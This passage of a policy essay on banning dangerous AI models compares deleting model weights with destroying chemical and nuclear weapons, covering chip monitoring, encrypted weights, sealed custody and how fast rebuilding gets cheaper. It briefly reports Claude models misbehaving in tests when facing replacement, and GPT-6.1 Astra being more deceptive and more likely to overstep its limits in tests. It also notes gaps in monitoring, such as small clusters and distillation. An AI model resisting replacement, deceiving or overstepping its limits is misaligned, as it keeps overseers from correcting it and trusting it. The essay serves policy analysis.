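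Scher and colleagues estimated how easily governments could find clusters of different sizes. The training times below use the chip speed assumed in their draft.

| H100 chips in one place | How easy to find | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Copies of an eight-chip model it could run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Easy | 3 hours | 12,500 |
| 10,000 | Probably easy | 28 hours | 1,250 |
| 1,000 | Unclear | 12 days | 125 |
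| 100 | Possibly quite difficult below this size | 4 months | 12 |
| 16 | Likely to be challenging | 2 years | 2 |

A 16-chip site is too slow for banned training to be practical, but it could run two copies of a finished model on its first day. Scher and colleagues say the treaty might have to lower its monitoring threshold to eight chips. An eight-chip threshold still wouldn't cover a model compressed enough to run on four chips.

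Barnett suggests limiting small buyers' direct purchases of AI chips and encouraging them to rent computing power from large data centres instead. This would keep more chips where inspectors can reach them, but it wouldn't recover chips that buyers already own. If inspectors stopped trusting their monitoring equipment, governments could switch the chips off as a last resort and let rivals confirm that the chips had no power, but this would also stop all their lawful uses.

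### Tying weights to particular chips

Cryptographic erasure depends on control of the keys, and some researchers want to build that control into AI hardware. One use of such hardware, listed in the technical memo *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), is encrypting a model's weights so that only specified devices can use them. A secure processor would check whether each computation followed agreed rules, and the hardware would permanently disable itself if anyone tampered with it.

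Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, write that if a treaty only has to reveal past violations, it is enough for the enclosure around the chip to show signs of tampering. If the hardware has to prevent future violations, the enclosure must also disable the chip before an intruder can extract its secret keys.

A treaty could use such chips to make a model erasable. During training, the chips would encrypt the weights before sending them to storage, so every checkpoint and backup would be unreadable from the start. Only approved chips would have the key, and they would decrypt the weights inside their protected area. If governments later banned the model, they would destroy every copy of the key, making all the encrypted copies of the weights useless, including any that inspectors had never found. The memo doesn't discuss destroying the key.

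Two governments could share control of the key. Suppose that the key *K* combines two random strings of bits, *A* and *B*:

*K* = *A* ⊕ *B*

The symbol ⊕ means comparing the strings bit by bit and writing 1 where they differ and 0 where they match. One government holds *A* and the other holds *B*. Neither string alone reveals anything about *K*, because every possible key is still equally likely. Approved chips would need both strings to start the model. Once the chips had erased *K*, either government could lock the weights for good by destroying its own string. It would have to trust the chips, but it wouldn't have to trust the other government's promise to delete anything.

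One unencrypted copy defeats the arrangement, because any suitable chip can run it without the key and destroying the key doesn't affect it. Encryption therefore has to begin with the first step of training. A developer who encrypted only the finished model would still have readable checkpoints. The method can't control models that developers have already published. It also can't prevent distillation, in which someone trains a new model on an existing model's answers, because users receive those answers in readable form.

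Inspectors would therefore still have to show that no readable copy existed outside the protected chips. This is easier than proving that someone has deleted every copy, because inspectors could monitor the chips from the first day of training. But they would have to be there on that day, and the developer would need to have protected chips.

Petrie and Aarne estimate that manufacturers would need one to four years to add the hardware to all leading chip designs, and that the new chips would then need another 2.7 to 3.9 years to displace older ones in leading AI development. The changeover would take 3.7 to 7.9 years in total, ending between 2030 and 2034 if manufacturers started now. Fitting separate devices to existing chips would be quicker, but an attacker might find them easier to disconnect.

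### Sealed custody

The Chemical Weapons Convention allows each state up to one tonne of the most restricted chemicals, which include mustard and sarin, for purposes such as research. A state may make most of this only at a single small plant that the OPCW inspects. Even a full tonne of mustard would be very little compared with a stockpile like Pueblo's.

A ban on models could make a similar exception. Scientists might need a banned model to study how it became dangerous. Inspectors might need it to recognise models derived from it, since the tests by Zhu and colleagues compare two models' weights. A guarded site with no outside network connection could keep a copy, much as two laboratories keep the last official samples of smallpox virus.

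The drafters would have to limit computing power instead of quantity. A site with eight chips might run one copy for researchers but couldn't run thousands at once. Inspectors could count the chips, record who entered and check the stored file against its hash. These checks wouldn't reveal copies elsewhere, so sealed custody would have to be combined with another control.

Developers already store old models, although no outside body supervises their custody. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic says it will keep the weights of every model it has released, and of any model in significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. Its reasons are that researchers can still learn from old models, that some users value them, and that some Claude models misbehaved in tests when they faced replacement. It also says that models may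 have experiences or preferences that matter morally, which it calls its most speculative reason.

Retiring a model under this policy means closing public access while keeping the file. Claude Opus 3, retired on 5 January 2026, was the first to go through the full process, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, objects that the promise to keep the weights lasts only as long as the company, and suggests arranging for others to take over weights that aren't yet safe to release. Such an arrangement would matter a great deal for a dangerous model, because a bankrupt company's creditors might otherwise try to sell the weights.

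Anthropic also used to have a policy of deleting weights in some circumstances. Version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary rules on catastrophic risks, took effect in May 2025. Under that version, if a model needed stronger security than Anthropic could immediately provide, the company would first look for a temporary solution, such as an isolated network. If none was good enough, Anthropic wrote, "we will delete model weights". It expected this to happen rarely.

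Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, according to its published version history. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, contains no commitment to delete weights. For more than three months before the rewrite, the old deletion rule and the new preservation promise were both in effect. If Anthropic had found then that it couldn't secure a model it had already released, the rule would have required it to delete the weights and the promise would have required it to keep them.

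Anthropic says it rewrote the policy because the overall risk depends on all developers, and if only the careful ones pause, the least careful will determine the pace of development. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, says it is better to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments that a company won't follow, but notes that the new transparency measures still depend largely on the company's own reporting. A treaty couldn't rely on voluntary policies for either deletion or preservation, because companies can change their own policies.

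OpenAI confirmed on 28 September 2026 that it was shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had already trained, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, reports that in tests the model was more prone to deception than its predecessors and more likely to overstep its limits in pursuit of a task. But a company that decides not to release a model can still keep the weights, use them internally or train them further. Sealed custody would need outside inspectors and a rule about who could open the store. If governments wanted to avoid repeated postponements like those over destroying the smallpox stocks, it would also need a condition for ending custody.

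### Intrusion, cost and power

Monitoring a data centre means letting a rival near trade secrets, customers' private data and perhaps military work. Barnett points out that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted invasive inspections of nuclear sites under the START treaties despite deep mistrust, though world leaders are unlikely to accept the same for AI today. The precedent is also imperfect because someone who copied the weights in a data centre would have the model, whereas an inspector who counted missiles did not acquire one.

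Cankaya's design responds to this worry by keeping confidential data inside the building and giving inspectors only hashes and agreed answers. The MIRI draft would allow more automated checks and less access for foreign inspectors at sensitive sites. This might persuade armed forces to accept the treaty, but a government that wanted to cheat would probably do so at one of those sites.

Technology does less to ease the draft's restrictions on research. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance leading AI. Governments would interview these researchers and use whistleblowers and intelligence gathering to look for forbidden projects. Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is "normally a bad idea", but consider it necessary because better methods would undermine the limits on computation.

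The monitoring equipment may be affordable. Cankaya wants it to cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. Petrie and Aarne guess that developers could bear an extra 1 to 2% normally, 5% if regulations required it, and 20% if leaders strongly supported it. For a $500,000 cluster of 16 H100s, 1% is $5,000 and 20% is $100,000. These figures are targets and guesses because no one has yet installed such a system at scale.

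The benefits of models that nobody trains could be a much larger cost. Scher and colleagues reply that the draft leaves existing models running and allows exceptions, for example for self-driving cars. Whether the rest is worth giving up depends on how much the treaty would reduce the danger. Leaving aside its other benefits, a limit is worthwhile if

*p* × *D* > *C*

Here *p* is how much the limit lowers the probability of a catastrophe, *D* is the harm a catastrophe would do, and *C* is everything people give up because of the limit. Scher and colleagues write that many experts put the chance of human extinction from AI at around 10%, and they argue that no other field would accept such a risk. If *D* is human extinction, lowering the probability by even one percentage point would justify giving up a great deal. A critic could accept this reasoning and still reject the treaty by arguing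 that the experts' figures are guesses or that cheating would leave *p* close to zero.

Control over the world's AI chips would also give a few governments a great deal of power. The MIRI draft's monitoring methods include remote switches that would let the executive council, initially the United States and China, disable chips whose use it couldn't verify. A government could use similar controls against its domestic opponents. Baker and colleagues advise caution with tools that both monitor and enforce, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement. Petrie and Aarne propose chips that accept new rules only after enough of the designated parties have authorised them, and a public design so that outsiders can look for hidden controls.

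Scher and colleagues reply that power could become even more concentrated without a treaty, because one to ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence. That argument assumes that someone could build such a system fairly soon and keep control of it. Jackson's objection to the present situation doesn't depend on either assumption. Jackson thinks OpenAI was probably right to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, but argues that a private company shouldn't decide whether a potentially dangerous product reaches the public. A treaty could move such decisions to governments, though they may want the same models for their armed forces.

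## How far destruction is irreversible, for weapons and for models

A party that has given up a weapon or a model may later want it back. The Chemical Weapons Convention had to account for this in its definition of "destruction". Burning mustard agent does not stop a state from making more, so the Convention set a standard that a chemical plant could meet and added inspections of civilian industry with no end date.

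### "Essentially irreversible"

The Chemical Weapons Convention defines destruction separately for chemicals and munitions. A state must convert the chemicals "in an essentially irreversible way to a form unsuitable for production of chemical weapons" and make the munitions unusable "in an irreversible manner". Walker (2024) writes in *Lessons from the Chemical Weapons Convention Negotiations and Implementation* that the word "irreversible" appears nowhere else in the treaty. Walker worked on arms control at the British Foreign Office from 1985 to 2020 and had direct experience of the negotiations.

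The convention's text doesn't explain what "essentially" irreversible means. Walker thinks the negotiators probably relied on what any chemist would understand, that destruction means breaking the bonds that hold the poisonous molecule together. Lewisite, a blister agent, shows why they needed the qualifier. It contains arsenic, an element that no chemical process can destroy. A state could recover the arsenic from the waste and make new agent, but Walker writes that starting afresh would be easier. On this reading, destruction is essentially irreversible if the waste gives a state no practical advantage over buying new ingredients.

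Mixing mustard agent with hot water doesn't clearly pass that test on its own. The main product, thiodiglycol, is a precursor of mustard agent and appears on one of the convention's lists. A state that stored it, instead of breaking it down further as Pueblo did, could make mustard agent again more easily than if it had to start from scratch.

Walker's minimum for munitions is to remove the agent, then deform the artillery shell or cut the bomb in half. Sending the scrap for recycling goes further, though a foundry could still cast new shells from the same steel. The treaty requires "irreversible" destruction for munitions but only "essentially irreversible" destruction for the agent, even though munitions are easier to make again.

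Destroying chemical weapons does not remove the knowledge of how to make them, or the ingredients, many of which civilian factories use every day. The negotiators of the Chemical Weapons Convention therefore planned a second phase to prevent what they came to call "re-emergence". Inspectors visit four categories of civilian plants, and the rules are strictest for the most dangerous chemicals.

Governments have disagreed about how long to monitor converted weapons factories. After ten years of inspections, Russia objected to any further checks, while other members of the OPCW's Executive Council wanted modest ones. In 2012 they settled on at least one more inspection and five more years of monitoring. Walker concludes that a treaty can't specify the checks it will need more than a decade later and can only give some body the power to decide. Governments relaxed the checks on converted factories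 over time, but they would probably have to tighten checks on AI models, because training a model of a given ability gets cheaper every year.

### Whether irreversibility comes in degrees

The longest argument about what "irreversible" means concerns nuclear weapons. In 2000 the parties to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty agreed that a "principle of irreversibility" should apply to disarmament, without settling what it meant. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie, 2023) starts from a 2011 study by Cliff, Elbahtimy and Persbo, which placed disarmament on a scale by how costly and difficult rearming would be. At the low end, a state takes its warheads apart but keeps the components and the factories. At the high end, it gives up the weapons and every means of producing them. Ritchie would extend the scale to civilian reactors and fuel plants, since a state that has them can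 rearm more easily.

Ritchie accepts that no process can guarantee irreversibility. A state determined to rearm, whatever the time and cost, will probably succeed. Governments can still aim for "adequate" irreversibility, a distinction Ritchie takes from a 2018 paper for an international group on disarmament verification. How irreversible a state's disarmament is depends on its intent as well as its capacity, so disarmament is more likely to last where people no longer see the weapons as useful or legitimate.

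Ford (2024), in *Critiquing the "Irreversibility" of Nuclear Disarmament*, calls the term "irreversibility" dishonest. Any state that has built nuclear weapons from nothing can do so again, and Ford expects the second attempt to be far easier because everyone now knows it is possible. Ford agrees that the time and cost of rearming are worth studying, but these are matters of degree, and "irreversible" is absolute. Ford adds that irreversible disarmament cannot be a duty, because it is impossible.

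Ford also doubts that irreversibility is always desirable. After the Cold War, the United States kept some retired warheads in storage as insurance, and Ford argues that without them it would have reduced its deployed forces more slowly. Some supporters of abolition have wanted reversibility too. In *The Abolition* (1984), Jonathan Schell proposed that former nuclear powers keep the ability to rebuild their arsenals, so that none could gain much by cheating. Ford thinks this would probably fail. The economist Thomas Schelling thought so too, and warned that countries would keep plans for rapid rearmament and rush to carry them out in a crisis.

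Ford is right about the word "irreversible", and the chemical negotiators seem to have seen the problem when they added "essentially". But Ford and Ritchie disagree less on substance than they appear to. Ford complains that the United States shrank its weapons industry so far after the Cold War that reviving it is "difficult, slow, and expensive", and he describes this as a high degree of irreversibility. He is treating irreversibility as a matter of degree, as Ritchie does. His complaint also fits badly with the claim that building the weapons a second time would be far easier.

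The drafters of a ban on AI models could set a minimum reconstitution time instead of requiring irreversible destruction. For example, they might require that no party be able to run a banned model again within two years. Other governments would then know roughly how much warning to expect, provided they could detect the attempt. Schell's kind of deterrence, in which rivals disarm but keep the ability to rearm, would be more dangerous with models than with warheads. If two rivals each kept a sealed copy, either could have it running within hours, which would leave diplomats little time to stop a race.

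### Forgetting how to build a weapon

In 1995 the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued that the world could partly "uninvent" nuclear weapons. Their argument depends on the difference between explicit and tacit knowledge, and Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes their definitions. Explicit knowledge is information that people can put into words or symbols, so it can be "stored, copied and transferred by impersonal means", for example in computer files. Tacit knowledge is knowledge that nobody has put into words, and perhaps nobody can. People learn it mostly by working alongside someone who has it.

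Part of MacKenzie and Spinardi's evidence came from Los Alamos, the American laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs. In an article for The Independent, they recount that the physicist Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join because the work would be too easy. The physicists expected the hard part to be producing plutonium and enriched uranium. The laboratory ended up with several thousand staff, many working on engineering problems the physicists had underestimated.

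MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed weapons designers, who described a kind of judgement that takes years of designing and testing to acquire. If all design work stopped and the last experienced designers retired without training successors, that judgement would disappear. A state could still build a bomb from the surviving documents, but it would partly be reinventing the weapon.

Some historical evidence supports this. Spies gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb in 1945, but the Soviets didn't test a copy until August 1949. They had to produce the plutonium during those four years, so it is unclear how much of the delay was due to missing skill.

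A clearer case is Fogbank, the code name of a secret material that the United States made for some of its warheads until about 1989. When the country needed more in the 2000s, it could no longer make it. GAO reported in 2009 that the government had kept few records of the process and that almost all the staff who knew it had left. Los Alamos later found that the material needed an impurity left by the original process, and that the workers of the 1980s hadn't known this. The United States had lost the skill in less than twenty years, despite a large budget and an unbroken weapons programme. It recovered the skill after several years, so "uninvention" in this case meant delay and expense.

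Ritchie makes a similar point about whole weapons programmes. Governments have to keep paying for them, replacing equipment and training recruits. Once governments stop, the parts of a programme become steadily harder to put back together.

### When a file holds the skill

A model's weights fit neither of MacKenzie and Spinardi's definitions well. The model's ability resembles tacit knowledge in that nobody can write down the rules by which a trillion numbers produce a working computer program. But the ability is stored in a file, so anyone can copy it exactly without understanding it. An engineer's skill is lost if the engineer retires without training anyone, whereas a model left on a disk for twenty years can do as much as before, as long as the disk still works.

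Uninvention is therefore a poor strategy against abilities that a finished model already has. Suppose a state disbands a team of fifty specialists who broke into foreign computer networks but keeps a model that can do the same work. Rebuilding the team would take years of recruiting and training, while the state would need only chips to run the model again.

Such a model could also make other weapons harder to uninvent, because new engineers could consult it after their predecessors had retired. But no record mentioned the impurity in Fogbank, so a model trained on the records would have lacked that information too. It might still have helped the staff find the cause sooner.

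Training new models, however, still takes a lot of skill. Magic, an American company developing AI to write software and do AI research, describes its experience in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026). Its first attempts at larger models failed in many different ways, and many changes that improved tiny models did nothing for big ones. Its engineers made progress through tens of separate improvements and a long search for bugs. If governments broke up all such teams for twenty years, some of this skill might be lost, as the knowledge of how to make Fogbank was.

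That possibility is shrinking as AI systems take over research. Barnett notes that restrictions on human researchers would be far less effective once AI systems could automate their work. The skill of training models would then be stored in the weights of other models, so governments could not count on it disappearing as researchers retired.

### Three ways to get a model back

How long a party needs to recover a deleted model depends mainly on what else it kept.

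A party that kept a copy of the model can have it running within minutes, or within about a day if someone has to fetch a disk from another city, at almost no cost.

If it deleted every copy but kept the training code and data, it can train the model again. The time is the number of operations divided by the speed of all the chips together:

time = operations ÷ (chips × operations per chip per second)

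Retraining a model that needed 10²⁶ operations would take about 12 days on 100,000 H100 chips, nearly four months on 10,000, and more than three years on 1,000, assuming, as MIRI's draft treaty does, that each chip performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second. In each case, retraining would take about 28 million chip-hours and cost $56 million at an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, which a large company or a government could easily afford. The real cost would be higher because this leaves out failed runs and the later stages of training, but the party has already done the expensive research.

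A retained training set of 30 trillion tokens, at about four bytes each, would take up 120 terabytes. That is 120 times the size of a one-terabyte model, but it would still fit on a few large disks. An order to delete a model would therefore achieve little unless it also covered the code and the data.

Retraining also creates a legal problem, because a ban on a named model and its derivatives wouldn't cover a model retrained from different random numbers. The retrained model would have different weights but much the same abilities, and a test like the one by Zhu and colleagues would class the two models as unrelated.

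If the party kept nothing, it would have to rebuild from published methods and public data. At first this would cost much more than retraining, because its engineers would have to repeat experiments whose results they no longer had. But other people keep publishing better methods, so rebuilding becomes cheaper even if the party does nothing.

### How quickly rebuilding gets cheaper

Suppose that the computation needed to reach a fixed level of ability falls by a factor *g* every year. After *t* years:

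cost(*t*) = cost(0) ÷ *g*ᵗ

A model that takes 10²⁶ operations today falls below the 10²⁴ ceiling in MIRI's draft treaty when *g*ᵗ reaches 100, so:

*t* = log 100 ÷ log *g*

Barnett cites estimates of *g* from 3 to 60. A *g* of 3 gives 4.2 years, and a *g* of 60 gives 1.1 years. The estimate of 3 comes from models trained between 2012 and 2023 and counts only pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three other estimates, all between about 3 and 4.

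The figure of 60 comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025). For each level of ability, Scher identified the models from 2023 to 2025 that had reached it with less computation than any before, and drew a line through them. The slope of that line gives the rate of progress at that level. The weighted average of the slopes is 60× per year, and the median is 16×. Scher forecast a rate of about 20× for the following year, with an 80% chance that the true value lay between 2× and 200×. These rates measure "catch-up" progress, or how fast later developers can match something that already exists, which is what matters for rebuilding a banned model.

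Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) found that published estimates for pretraining run from 1.1 to 300, including their margins of error. Its best guess for all stages of training is about 10, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* finds about 1.6 when the data and model size stay fixed, which is near the bottom of the published range.

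| Yearly factor *g* | What it measures | Years from 10²⁶ to 10²⁴ operations | Years from 10²⁶ to 10²² operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | Better algorithms only, with fixed data and model size | 9.8 | 19.6 |
| 3 | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 4.2 | 8.4 |
| 10 | Best guess for all training, early 2026 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| 16 | Catch-up progress, 2023–2025, median | 1.7 | 3.3 |
| 60 | Catch-up progress, 2023–2025, weighted average | 1.1 | 2.2 |

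The last column uses the draft treaty's threshold for needing approval, which an undeclared cluster of 16 H100s could reach in a week. Barnett's extreme case is a single consumer graphics card that could train a dangerous model, in which case control through computing power would probably fail. A card that performed 10¹⁴ operations a second would perform about 3 × 10²¹ in a year. At *g* = 10, a model that initially needed 10²⁶ operations would come within the card's reach after four and a half years, if the card had enough memory.

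Nothing comparable has happened to mustard agent, which armies first used in 1917. The time needed to rebuild a chemical arsenal changes slowly enough for inspectors to rely on an estimate of it. The time needed to rebuild a model changes so quickly that an estimate is accurate only on the day someone makes it.

### Why the rate could be lower

The formula uses the same *g* for large and small models, but *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* found that *g* is higher for large ones. The paper compared the older LSTM design with the Transformer, which current language models use, at different amounts of computation. According to Epoch AI, the Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. By the paper's estimate, improvements that grow with scale account for close to 90% of the efficiency gained by 2023, measured logarithmically.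 Progress for small models has been far slower than people assumed. Someone trying to reproduce a 10²⁶-operation model with 10²² operations would therefore lose part of the benefit, so the waits in the last column of the table may be too short.

Better data seem to have improved training efficiency more than better algorithms have. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on every combination of public recipes and public text collections from 2019 to 2025. The newer data made training 12 times as efficient, and the newer recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. Multiplied together, these gains come to a factor of about 44 over six years, or 1.9 a year. Their largest runs used only 10¹⁹ operations, so the rate could well differ for leading models. But if data are the main source of progress, a treaty that restricted only research into algorithms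 would miss most of it. Public text collections are also files, and governments can't recall them any more than they can recall open weights.

Some of the measured progress depends on other models still being available. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, a small 2019 model that learned from a larger one, BERT. It kept 97% of BERT's performance with only 3% of the computation. A party that could query a model similar to the banned one might rebuild it with far less computation than the formula suggests. If a ban had removed all such models, this method would be unavailable and *g* would fall.

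Governments could also lower *g* directly by restricting research, as MIRI's draft proposes. If they brought it down to 1.2, the fall from 10²⁶ to 10²⁴ would take 25 years, instead of two years under Epoch AI's best guess for *g*. But they can't take back what is already public, and Barnett classes progress in algorithms as almost impossible to reverse.

Recent results suggest that the low estimates are out of date for large models. In September 2026 Magic matched the base version of DeepSeek-V4-Pro (the model after pretraining) with about one-fiftieth of the computation, at a cost of about $500,000. Magic says it used half the computation used to pretrain GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, which makes it about 1.6 × 10²³ operations. DeepSeek's training therefore took roughly 8 × 10²⁴ operations, well over the draft treaty's ceiling. Magic stayed well under the ceiling and matched the model in the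 same year DeepSeek published it.

The comparison measures how well the two models predict unseen text, and the saving in computation varied by subject. Magic needed 1/21 as much computation as DeepSeek for mathematics papers and 1/120 as much for computer science papers. A single value of *g* can obscure such differences, which would matter for a ban aimed at one dangerous ability.

### Evidence from pretraining loss

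In November 2026 OpenAI published a measure of progress that doesn't depend on public benchmarks. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports how well the company's base models predict unseen text. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options a model is choosing between at each token, so lower is better. Its logarithm is the pretraining loss.

OpenAI tested 13 models on a fixed sample of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) analysed the results for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February 2026, 7.1 times as fast.

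This evidence doesn't justify multiplying *g* by seven, because loss falls when a developer uses more computation as well as when its methods improve, and the graph doesn't separate the two. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, offers an ordinary explanation, that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years and then released two years of accumulated research at once in about March 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, sees little change in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and then a huge leap to GPT-6.2. That pattern fits both gw's account and a lasting acceleration, and we should be able to tell which is right after a few more models.

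Pretraining loss also leaves out a large part of what makes a model capable. After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning, rewarding the model for good results on tasks. Kaplan (2026), who published Anthropic's loss curve in reply to OpenAI, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the measure doesn't depend on this second stage. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and that much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. A party rebuilding a banned model might therefore start from a lawful open-weight model and pay only for the second stage. MIRI's draft accounts for this possibility by capping further training of existing models.

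Pachocki proposed that AI companies use perplexity to set common limits, which each would promise not to cross until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. For a ban, such a limit would have one clear advantage over a ceiling on computation, because better training methods let a developer do more with a fixed number of operations but don't change how well a model at a given perplexity predicts text. Companies would first need a common test because, as Mowshowitz notes, scores are hard to compare between models that divide text into tokens differently.

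Lorica reports two further objections from Anthropic. Companies that had reached the limit would have a reason to push reinforcement learning harder, which brings its own safety problems. They could also spend the wait looking for better ways to train. If a ban stopped training but allowed this research, the banned model would keep getting cheaper to rebuild while the ban lasted.

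## How chemical munitions degrade and how models become outdated

A party to a ban might keep a banned item in storage without using or destroying it. In a stored chemical munition, the agent slowly breaks down and the casing rusts. A stored model file stays the same, but within a year most users will have moved on to a better model.

### What storage does to chemical weapons

Sarin breaks down on contact with water, and traces of water left over from manufacture are enough to start the process. The reaction releases hydrogen fluoride, which forms an acid that speeds up the breakdown and corrodes metal. Manufacturers can slow it by purifying the sarin and adding a stabiliser that absorbs the acid.

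Iraq never became good at making nerve agents that lasted in storage. A declassified US Defense Intelligence Agency report (DIA, 1996) put the purity of sarin from Iraq's plant at Samarra at 20 to 50%, compared with 90% for sarin made in a laboratory. Ekeus (2003), who led UNSCOM until 1997, wrote in *Iraq's Real Weapons Threat* that Iraqi nerve agents deteriorated after a couple of weeks in drums or filled munitions. The United Nations' *Overview of the chemical weapon programme of Iraq* (2006) says that Iraq couldn't make chemical weapons good enough to keep in reserve during its war with Iran. After the war, it worked on purer agents, on VX and on binary weapons.

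Iraq's nerve agents spoiled so quickly that its stock mattered less than its capacity to make more. Ekeus thought that after the Gulf War, Iraq planned to keep its engineers, ingredients and production methods, and to send fresh agent straight to the front if another war came. The Iraq Survey Group later found no credible sign that production had resumed. Still, finding empty bunkers can't reassure inspectors much when a country's sarin would have spoiled in storage anyway.

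Well-made sarin lasts much longer. The United States stopped producing it in 1957 and filled its M55 rockets with it in the 1960s. Workers at Blue Grass were still draining those rockets in 2023. The aluminium warheads had aged worse than the sarin. Acid from the sarin's breakdown corroded the metal, and some rockets leaked in their bunkers.

DIA expected all of Iraq's ready-mixed agents to have a limited shelf life, but mustard agent kept very well. CASI, a British group that campaigned against sanctions on Iraq, quotes measurements UNSCOM made in 1997 and 1998 on about a dozen mustard shells. After seven years the mustard was still 94 to 97% pure. If it started out pure and lost the same share every year, it lost 0.4 to 0.9% a year and would take 80 to 160 years to lose half. It probably contained impurities from the start, in which case it was decaying even more slowly.

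UNMOVIC, the UN commission that took over from UNSCOM, got a similar result when it sampled ten more Iraqi shells in February 2003, according to its 2004 report, *A summary of Iraq's chemical and biological munitions*. Each shell held about 3.5 litres (roughly 4.4 kg) of mustard. A laboratory found that the mustard was highly pure at least twelve years after Iraq had filled the shells.

Mustard can also thicken in storage, as its molecules link together (polymerise) into a tar-like solid. According to the Iraq Survey Group, many of the mustard shells that inspectors destroyed in Iraq in 1993 and 1994 contained partly polymerised agent. The US Army had more than 15,000 mustard shells at Blue Grass, and X-rays in 2011 showed that the agent in many of them had partly solidified. It was still dangerous, but the planned machinery couldn't have drained it properly, so workers destroyed the shells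 whole in a detonation chamber.

### Old chemical weapons

A chemical munition usually loses its military value long before it becomes harmless. An army needs shells that fit the gun, fly straight and burst on time, but even a splash of agent from an old shell can hurt someone who digs it up. According to US intelligence findings reprinted in National Review, coalition forces had recovered about 500 munitions containing degraded mustard or sarin in Iraq since 2003, and officials considered the agents still hazardous and potentially lethal.

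Old munitions are expensive to deal with partly because disposal teams often can't move them or trust their markings. According to the United Nations, Iraq marked some of its chemical munitions as ordinary ones, so even Iraqis had trouble telling them apart. Munitions damaged in the Gulf War were too dangerous to transport, so workers blew them open and burned them. Some rockets that had held sarin stayed in a bomb-damaged bunker, which workers sealed with concrete, brick and earth. Iraq promised to check the seals every month.

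After March 2003 nobody outside Iraq could confirm that it was doing so. In June 2014 the Islamic State captured the site. American officials thought the rockets were too decayed to use, but Iraq, which had joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2009, still had to deal with the bunkers. The OPCW confirmed in 2018 that Iraq had finished.

The convention has lighter rules for old chemical weapons from the two world wars, set out in their own part of the Verification Annex (OPCW edition). A state must report what it knows about these weapons and has 180 days to report a new find. Once inspectors have confirmed that a munition dates from before 1925, the state may treat it as toxic waste under its own laws. A munition made from 1925 to 1946 qualifies as old only if it has deteriorated too far to use. The state must still destroy it, but can ask for more time. If a munition from those years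 is still usable, it is subject to the same counts, seals and deadlines as any other chemical weapon.

How much scrutiny a rusty shell from 1940 gets therefore depends on whether it is usable, but governments never agreed on how to judge that. Walker recounts in *Lessons from the Chemical Weapons Convention Negotiations and Implementation* that the negotiators left the criteria to a preparatory commission, which also failed to settle them. Walker thinks the judgment should have been simple, since an ammunition expert can look for heavy rust, leaks or damage to the driving band, the soft metal ring that makes a shell spin. A ruined shell with fairly pure agent inside is harder to classify, because someone might recover the agent and put it into a new munition, if they could open the old one without getting hurt. The OPCW's inspectors used criteria that a few member states had supplied, and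 Walker says the lack of agreement made no practical difference.

### How long a file lasts

The disks that hold weights fail, though the weights themselves don't lose purity. Flash memory stores data as electric charge, which leaks away. The industry standard for consumer solid-state drives requires a heavily used drive to keep its data for only a year without power. Makers of magnetic tape usually promise about thirty years. A forgotten disk may therefore stay readable for less time than the virus in the forgotten smallpox vials in Maryland stayed viable.

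An owner who wants to keep a model can easily avoid losing it. Suppose it keeps three copies in different cities, each disk has a 2% chance of failing in any year, and the owner replaces failed disks every January. The chance that all three fail in the same year is 0.02³, or eight in a million. Over fifty years, the chance of losing the model is about 0.04%. A state that wanted usable sarin for fifty years would have to keep producing it, which inspectors might notice.

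The owner also needs software that can run the model. OpenAI's code for GPT-2, a 2019 model, requires a version of TensorFlow that Google no longer maintains. Programmers have since rewritten the code for newer tools, so GPT-2 still runs. In 2023 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy wrote a program that runs Llama 2 in about 700 lines of C, a programming language from the 1970s. Recent models have more complicated designs, but anyone with a full description of the design could write a similar program for them. A determined owner could probably get around obsolete software with a few weeks of work.

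The information in a model does go out of date. A model trained in 2024 contains no information about a program written in 2026, but its user can often get around this by including the program in the prompt.

### Relative and absolute ageing

People call a model outdated when newer ones are better, and this relative ageing happens quickly. The best score on Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many tests, has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. The March 2023 version of GPT-4, then the leading model, scored 126. By April 2026, GPT-5.5 Pro led with 159.

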